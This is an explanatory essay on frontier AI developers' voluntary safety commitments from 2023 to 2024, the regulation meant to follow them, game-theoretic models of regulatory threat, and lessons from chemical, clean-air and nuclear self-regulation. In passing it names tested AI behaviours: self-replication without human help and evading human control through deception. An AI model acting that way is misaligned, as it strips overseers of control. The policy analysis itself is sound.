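# The retreat from AI safety regulation and its effect on developers' voluntary safety commitments

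## Voluntary safety commitments and the laws they were meant to precede, 2023–2024

AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies building the most capable AI models about how they will test those models, guard them against theft and decide whether to release them. Leading developers began making these promises in 2023, when few laws anywhere dealt with such models. The governments that collected the promises treated them as a step toward binding rules, which some places later adopted. From 2025, however, several governments repealed, delayed or narrowed safety rules, or dropped their plans for them, citing growth and competitiveness. This retreat raises the question of whether voluntary safety promises can last when governments turn away from requiring them.

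The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remained voluntary, while a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law required when the developer made it and that the developer can withdraw. Discussions of AI policy often conflate such promises with company policies, technical standards and laws, although they differ in who can change them and who can enforce them.

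| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment: a public promise | The company that made it | No regulator enforces the promise as such, though general laws against deception still apply; staff, customers and critics can press for it |
| Frontier safety framework: a company's own document on how it will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply | The company, by whatever procedure it has set itself | The company's own officers and board |
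| Technical standard: an agreed method, for example for testing a model | The body that issues it | Nobody, until a law or a contract refers to it |
| Legal duty | A legislature, or an official with the power to make the rule | Public authorities and courts |

A framework may contain commitments, but it need not. A company can publish a careful description of its plans and promise nothing.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

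On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a fact sheet released that day, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration announced the companies' promises and its own plans to issue an executive order on AI and pursue bipartisan legislation.

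The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the companies' eight commitments, two of which concern safety. The companies agreed to red-team their models, with both their own staff and outside experts trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. The companies also agreed to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards.

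Two more commitments concern security. Each company would protect its unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model does, by limiting access to staff who needed it for their jobs and by watching for insider threats. Each would also offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining four commitments fall under trust. The companies would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of every significant new model, prioritize research on social risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

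The eight commitments vary widely in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with its new model, and researchers did score the companies on their pledges in 2025. It is much harder to tell when a company has failed to "work toward" sharing information or to "prioritize" research. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so they excluded products already on sale. The companies promised to test for dangers and report on them, but none of the eight commitments required them to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

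According to the document, the companies intended their commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...", and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Read literally, the clause lets the commitments end only when law replaces them, so a company could not cite it as permission to drop them because the government no longer wanted to regulate. But the clause records only an intention, so it gave nobody an obvious way to hold a company to its commitments.

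### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Two months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went much further with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first version of which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). The general idea came from ARC Evals, later renamed METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities.

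The policy is a set of if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The level of ability at which a commitment takes effect is called a capability threshold. Anthropic arranged its thresholds on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give weapons-related information that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic specified ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and higher levels for later, promising to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

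A model could cross the ASL-3 threshold by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by making a biological weapon easier to build than it would be with search engines and textbooks. It could also cross the threshold by showing early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, for which Anthropic set a bar of a 50% success rate over a listed set of tasks. Anthropic set no numerical bar for misuse. It was still developing those tests with biosecurity experts, and it conceded that evaluations of this kind were "fundamentally difficult". The threshold depended on the model's underlying knowledge and capabilities, with no credit for safety training, because someone who stole the weights could cheaply remove that training.

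Anthropic promised to test its models during training as well as after it, each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold and every three months to catch gains from later tuning. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better methods as if they were additional computing power. Because a model might become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed to design the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would reach ASL-3 at an effective compute of *C*, the test should trigger from *C*/6 onward. In the worst case, one test falls just below *C*/6 and finds nothing, and the next comes when effective compute has grown fourfold, to about two thirds of *C*. Anthropic would still learn of the problem before the model reached ASL-3, which would take a further 1.5-fold increase in effective compute. This assumes that the tests reveal a model's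 full capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on them.

If a model reached a test's warning threshold, the company needed ASL-3 containment measures before it could continue training. These chiefly meant security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so without significant expense. Before releasing the model, or even using it internally, the company also needed deployment measures. These required that world-class experts fail to get seriously useful help from the model after spending many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject. Software had to screen users' requests and the model's answers, and the company had to be ready to fix newly found weaknesses quickly. When it announced the policy, Anthropic distinguished its commitment not to deploy a model that failed expert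 red-teaming from "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", such as the one made in July.

Anthropic's policy included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards exist. If the containment measures were not ready, the company would stop training and study the model. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights at once and its senior officers would consider deleting them. Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic described the pause as perhaps the most notable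 aspect of the policy and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a very narrow escape clause, a term that lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals do not apply similar ones. Anthropic could envisage a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening, and a footnote ruled out treating a model as safer because other companies' models were equally dangerous, on the ground that this would start a race to the bottom.

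The more practical way for Anthropic to escape a commitment was to amend the policy. Its board of directors could do so after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body of outside trustees, provided that the company published the change before acting on it. A designated officer would report to both bodies each quarter on the company's compliance. These rules constrained a chief executive who wanted to move quickly, but they were all internal to Anthropic, and nobody outside had a right to insist on the original wording.

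### How a company policy was to lead to law

Anthropic gave its fullest account of the reasoning behind the policy when replacing it in February 2026, describing a "theory of change" with four parts (Anthropic, 2026). Making safeguards a condition of launching a model would lead staff to build them sooner. Rivals would then imitate the policy in a "race to the top", and their policies would grow into industry standards or feed into legislation. As models crossed the thresholds, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and share the evidence with other companies and governments to build a consensus about the risk. At the highest levels, where safeguards had to withstand attackers with the resources of a state, the company recognised that it probably could not manage alone, and it hoped that governments would by then see the danger and coordinate the response.

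Anthropic's policy depended mostly on that last hope. The ASL-3 measures were expensive, but a rich company could buy or build them. For higher levels, Anthropic was counting on governments to help supply safeguards it could not supply itself. Its promise to pause applied at every level whether governments acted or not, so if they failed to act, the company would eventually have to pause alone or rewrite its policy.

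A company's explanation for giving up part of a policy is imperfect evidence of what it thought when it adopted the policy. The September 2023 announcement supports some of Anthropic's explanation. In it, Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top if other laboratories adopted the standard, and offered the document as "useful inspiration to policymakers". But it did not mention needing governments' help at the higher levels. A reader in 2023 would more naturally have thought Anthropic was ready to pause on its own, and the word "unilaterally" in its submission to the British government supports that reading.

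### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seemed to follow this example quickly, publishing its own framework on 18 December 2023. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both before and after safeguards. For biological weapons, for instance, a model would score "high" if it could help someone with an introductory university course in biology create a known threat. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would develop further only those that scored high or below.

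OpenAI's framework is structured like Anthropic's, but its decision-making rules were softer. By default, the chief executive or someone the chief executive named made decisions on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group, which could not block them. The board could reverse those decisions. Changes to the framework went through the same process, so OpenAI's directors could veto changes, whereas Anthropic's had to approve them beforehand. OpenAI promised more external evaluation, which is testing or auditing of a developer's models or safeguards by people outside the company. Qualified third parties were to audit its scores.

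Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its framework next, on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These were the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm. "Early warning" tests would show when a model was approaching one of these levels. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the laboratory planned to repeat the tests whenever the computing power behind a model had grown sixfold, or after three months of fine-tuning.

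The framework was less definite about what Google DeepMind would do after a warning. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the response should take account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks". They called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the document often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and that it tied no particular safeguard to any particular test result. It was useful for Google DeepMind to tell the public its plans, but the company could later change them without breaking a promise.

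These documents do not show whether a rival's example, as the race to the top would predict, or a government's request influenced developers more. Anthropic counts them as a success for its theory, and OpenAI's framework acknowledges other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies. But in the autumn of 2023 the British government was also urging developers to adopt policies of this kind, under the name Responsible Capability Scaling, and Dragan and colleagues used that name for the approach they were following.

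### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Governments then asked the wider industry for such frameworks. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The seven American companies that had signed commitments the previous July also signed these. Other signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Elon Musk's xAI.

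*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) adopts the if-then form. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds, and state what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Google signed four days after announcing a framework that, according to its critic, contained no commitments. For most of the 16 companies, this was their first promise of any kind to hold back a model.

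The commitment's strength depended on thresholds that each company had yet to write for itself, with input from governments "as appropriate". A company could later change its approach if it published its reasons, and it could withhold commercially sensitive information. It had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would take part in checking its compliance. The signatories appointed no authority to decide whether a threshold was well chosen or whether a model had crossed it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that governments at the summit aimed to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers before the French meeting. Shared thresholds would have reduced the companies' control over where to set them.

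Several people who welcomed the Seoul text expected law to follow it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, saying the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said it helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The company executives quoted beside them were more enthusiastic about flexibility and best practice, although IBM's chief privacy officer also endorsed "effective regulation".

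The British government was less forthcoming. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the responsible department, asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. This was an early sign that developers could leave a public promise to a government unmet for months without visible penalty.

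### The law then in prospect

The first binding step in the United States came three months after the White House commitments, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 federal entities. Most of these concerned the government's own activities. The part that bound frontier developers, section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

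Under that section, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce was to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company would have to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster would have to report it as well.

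The order used computing power as a stand-in for "a serious risk" because nobody can measure that risk before a model exists. Until the Commerce Department set a better criterion, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold reflects the worry that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialized in biology.

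The order gave legal force to parts of two or three of the eight commitments, and only by requiring reports to the government. The companies had promised to test their models and protect their weights, and the largest developers would now have to report their test results and the protections they had in place. Section 4.2 did not forbid the release of a dangerous model or prescribe any safeguard. Other sections directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days, and the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing models that might help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. A developer reading the order in late 2023 had good reason to expect that such guidelines would later become binding.

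It also had reason to doubt that the duty would last, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record. Only Congress could have made the duty durable, and it never passed the bipartisan legislation that the Biden administration had said it would pursue.

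The European Union chose binding rules, which the legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators were issuing. Negotiators reached a deal on the Artificial Intelligence Act in December 2023. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council of member governments on 21 May, the same day that the 16 companies' promises came out in Seoul. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

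The Act's chapter on general-purpose models matters most to frontier developers. The text, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the European rules would cover more models, and sooner. The European Commission can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

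The EU AI Act's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* covers much of the same ground as the voluntary promises. A provider must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office; and keep the model and its hardware secure. The article requires providers to reduce risks, whereas the American order required only that they report. It leaves the details to other documents. Until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, to the extent that the standard covers the law's requirements.

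This describes the Act as first adopted; the EU amended it in July 2026. In 2024 its main effects on frontier developers were still to come. The duties for general-purpose models were to apply from 2 August 2025. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the rest. The Act also exposed a gap in the White House clause of July 2023, which did not specify whose regulations would release the companies from their promises. A developer could have argued that European law on "substantially the same issues" released it, even if American users never benefited from that law.

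### Late 2024

By autumn 2024, companies' voluntary commitments seemed to be in good shape. In August, METR had compared the existing frameworks and found that all of them used capability thresholds and committed the company to test whether its models were approaching them (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The Seoul signatories had until the French summit to publish their policies, and by March 2025 METR had nine more to examine (METR 2025). On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published a revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which restated its central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic also hoped that its approach to governing risk would be "exportable".

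As Trump prepared to return to office, neither the United States nor the EU had a rule in force that would have made a developer hold back a model it judged too dangerous. The only commitments to do so were the companies' own. Executive Order 14110 was in force, but it called for developers to share information, and the next president could revoke it. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on frontier developers. The European duties were most of a year away, and the code of practice that would spell them out was still in draft.

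## Why the prospect of regulation can hold a company to its promise

At the end of 2024, a developer that kept a promise to hold back a dangerous model could have lost months of sales while its rivals kept selling. One reason to expect developers to keep such promises anyway was regulatory threat, a company's expectation that poor conduct will bring binding rules or penalties. This expectation can restrain a company before a law exists, and the restraint can disappear when the company stops expecting one.

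### Two developers and a penalty

Suppose two developers have each promised to maintain a costly safeguard, such as a month of testing before every release. If both keep the promise, each earns 10. If only one drops the safeguard, it can release sooner and win customers, so it earns 13 and its rival earns 5. If both drop it, neither gets ahead, and accidents and public distrust reduce each developer's earnings to 7.

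With no government involved, each developer does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if the other keeps the safeguard, and 7 instead of 5 if the other drops it. This is a collective action problem, because both drop the safeguard and get 7, although each would get 10 if both kept it.

Suppose a developer that drops the safeguard expects a penalty of 10 with probability *p*. Its average earnings then fall by 10*p*, to 13 − 10*p* if it drops the safeguard alone and 7 − 10*p* if both developers do.

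| Chance of penalty | If the rival keeps its promise | If the rival drops the safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.4 | Keep: 10. Drop: 9 | Keep: 5. Drop: 3 | Both keep |
| *p* = 0.25 | Keep: 10. Drop: 10.5 | Keep: 5. Drop: 4.5 | Exactly one keeps |
| *p* = 0.1 | Keep: 10. Drop: 12 | Keep: 5. Drop: 6 | Neither keeps |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by keeping its promise at *p* = 0.4 and by dropping the safeguard at *p* = 0.1. At *p* = 0.25, each developer does better by doing the opposite of the other, so the stable outcomes are those in which one keeps its promise and earns 5 while the other drops the safeguard and earns 10.5. Either developer could be the one that earns 5. If the two must choose without knowing who will give way, there is also an equilibrium in which each keeps its promise half the time. In general, a developer will keep its promise alongside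 a rival that does the same only if *p* is above 0.3, and will keep it alone only if *p* is above 0.2.

The payoffs are invented, but two features of the example matter for the history that follows. When *p* is 0.4, both developers keep their promises and neither incurs the penalty, so an outsider might conclude that the threat had no effect. The effect of a political change also depends on the starting value of *p*. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 changes neither developer's conduct, but a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 leads both to break their promises, even if their values and technology stay the same.

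### When the law would fall on everyone

The example assumes that a government can single out the company that dropped its safeguard. In 2023, American developers had more reason to expect a new statute covering the whole industry, which is a much weaker threat.

Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the individual penalty is replaced by a statute that would lower each developer's payoff by 10. The statute has no chance of passing if both keep the safeguard, a 0.25 chance if one drops it and a 0.4 chance if both do. A developer that drops the safeguard alone earns 13 − 2.5 = 10.5, more than the 10 it would earn if both kept it. Its rival then earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by keeping its promise and 7 − 4 = 3 by dropping the safeguard too. Both therefore drop it and end up with 3. A 0.4 chance of a penalty was enough to protect the promise when the penalty applied only to a developer that broke it,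 but is not enough when it also applies to one that kept it.

The problem gets worse as the number of companies grows. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. If each company that broke them added 0.025 to the chance of a statute costing every signatory 10, a company that broke its word would bear an expected cost of 0.25, and the other fifteen would together bear 3.75. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds the same "classic free-rider problem" among AI developers. One careless company could devastate the whole industry, but each can cut corners and leave most of the cost to its competitors. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that bad performers may join a voluntary scheme to hide among good ones, and that members may shirk once they have joined.

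A coming law can also support a promise because developers would benefit from it. If it required both developers to maintain the safeguard, each would earn 10 instead of 7, so both should want it. A developer that expected such a law within two years could treat the cost of acting alone as temporary, and as money it would have to spend anyway. The White House commitments of July 2023, which the companies intended to keep until regulations replaced them, fit this reasoning well. Once such a law becomes unlikely, the developer can no longer expect the cost of acting alone to be temporary. Anthropic made a similar collective-action argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

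### Promising enough to keep the law away

Companies may also make promises to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* as a contest between an industry and the consumers who would benefit from regulation. Consumers must organise and lobby to get a law. If firms voluntarily restrain themselves enough, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the expense and effort. The economists compare this to a firm keeping a competitor out of its market, except that here the industry succeeds by making its opponents, the consumers, better off.

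For example, suppose a strict law is worth 10 to consumers and a campaign for it costs them 4. They would gain 6 by campaigning, so voluntary measures worth 7 are enough to stop them from campaigning. If a hostile government raises the cost of a successful campaign to 9, measures worth 2 are enough. On this account, companies offer less than the law would require, and they can reduce the offer as soon as a law becomes harder to obtain.

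Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases more where membership had grown. The proxy is imperfect because a growing conservation group can also embarrass a company or organise its customers, even when no new law is likely.

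Experimental evidence supports the other half of the theory, that promises reduce the demand for law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, political scientists presented voters, activists and government officials with voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Even fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. This counts against the view that the 2023 promises were a step toward legislation. When many companies sign a pledge, it looks like the beginning of an industry standard, but it may also persuade officials that they don't need to regulate.

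### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up if the first to build a very powerful AI won everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

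A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of ruining its own victory, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more to the outcome than recklessness does.

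Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which all teams know everyone's. Setting *μ* = 1 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
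| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes matters worse in every row, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. This complicates the usual case for openness. In this model, knowledge of capability intensifies the race, and publishing how capable a company's AI systems are is quite different from publishing how it protects them.

The teams in the model skimp on safety even though they would lose everything in a disaster. So the prospect of suffering from the harm they cause is not enough to make developers careful.

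Armstrong and colleagues included no regulator in their model, but one is easy to add. If a team expects a penalty of *k* for each unit of safety it gives up, whether or not it wins, the equilibrium safety level becomes *s* = (*μ*/*e*)(1/*n* + *k*). For two bitter rivals with *μ* = 1, an expected penalty of *k* = 0.25 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.75, and *k* = 0.5 raises it to 1. In this model safety falls smoothly as the threat of a penalty weakens, whereas in the two-developer example it collapses at a threshold. Both patterns could appear in the same company's policy, because a company can shorten its tests a little but either has a pause commitment or does not.

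The model's most doubtful assumption is that developers compete for a single prize. Developers release a series of products, and a company that comes second one month may lead the next. This gives them repeated chances to respond to one another's conduct, which the model leaves out.

### Evidence from chemicals, clean air and nuclear power

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough that researchers can measure its effects. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme perhaps most resembles the frontier safety frameworks in form. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and public opinion had turned against the whole industry. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but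 let companies choose their own targets. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and tracked how each firm's score changed from year to year. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

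The members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation in annual improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but most of the acceleration came from non-members, whose annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention toward the firms that had not joined.

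The finding that members improved more slowly is less secure than the rest. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left after the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up its members' improvement.

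Federal law requires chemical plants to report, in pounds, the known substances they release. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk that an AI developer's models create, so an equally empty AI promise would be harder to expose. On the other hand, a handful of frontier developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could. King and Lenox's study shows the weakness of a code without sanctions, but it compared members with non-members under the same laws, so it does not measure what happens when a government withdraws the threat of regulation.

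In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. They concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

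This supports only part of the theory of regulatory threat. In the two-developer example, any increase in *p* makes a promise safer. In the clean-air evidence, close surveillance helped, but facilities that were openly threatened when they made their promises followed through less, perhaps because a company that promises under duress mainly wants the regulator to leave it alone. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's view that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". But the facilities promised to obey an existing law that inspectors enforced, whereas AI developers promised things that no law required, and in 2023 no American agency had inspectors who could enter their laboratories.

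The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants, and gave it the authority to press individual members to change. According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO had 27 members at the time, and they supported it because they recognized that any one utility's actions affect them all. Ellis, a retired admiral who once ran INPO, said in a talk at Stanford that its leverage came from numerical grades, confidentiality, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said its oversight went "well beyond what the NRC does".

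INPO always had the backing of a government regulator. King and Lenox, citing Joseph Rees's study of the institute, describe the NRC as its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, wanted a similar body for offshore drilling, but said it should be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010).

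Devanney, a commentator who thinks little of the NRC, credits insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear plants in effect insure one another, so each has a direct financial interest in the others' safety. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, he writes, but a plant outside it could hardly get insured. The two explanations are hard to separate because every plant faced the regulator and the insurance pool at once. Both the NRC and the insurers could penalize an individual plant, which the threat of an industry-wide law cannot do.

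AI developers share some of the utilities' exposure to one another's accidents, but they have little else in common with them. The utilities needed a government licence to operate, and regulation had limited the competition between them. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and one may profit from another's disgrace. They have also not had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety association, as a possible "germ" of an INPO with a very long way to go, and proposes compulsory insurance to force companies into a shared scheme. Even INPO may be finding its model hard to extend. Several nuclear startups are balking at joining, according to *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of an E&E News article.

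King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care suffered from a lack of sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", people with the independence to judge a company and enough access to know what it was doing. Frontier AI had few such outsiders. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI. In that one analyst's judgment, the laboratories' voluntary commitments were the weakest in design, though they were also the ones in operation for the most capable systems. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, also rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios, because three of the mechanisms need a trusted third party to confirm what a company says about itself.

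### Reasons to doubt that the threat matters much

In the two-developer example, the penalty need not come from a government. A loss of more than 3 is enough to stop a developer from dropping its safeguard alone, and customers, insurers, courts or its own staff could impose it. Business customers, for example, may avoid a supplier they expect to cause a scandal. The developers may also restrain each other without a regulator. If each keeps its promise only as long as the other does, a developer that breaks its promise earns 13 once and 7 in every later round, instead of 10 in every round. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile for any developer that values each round at least half as much as the one before it.

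Some history suggests that companies also act for reasons other than the prospect of regulation. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the chemical industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. He and King had also found that larger and better-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, presumably because they had more reputation to lose. Anthropic adopted its pause commitment in September 2023, before any American rule for frontier models existed, and described the decision as unilateral.

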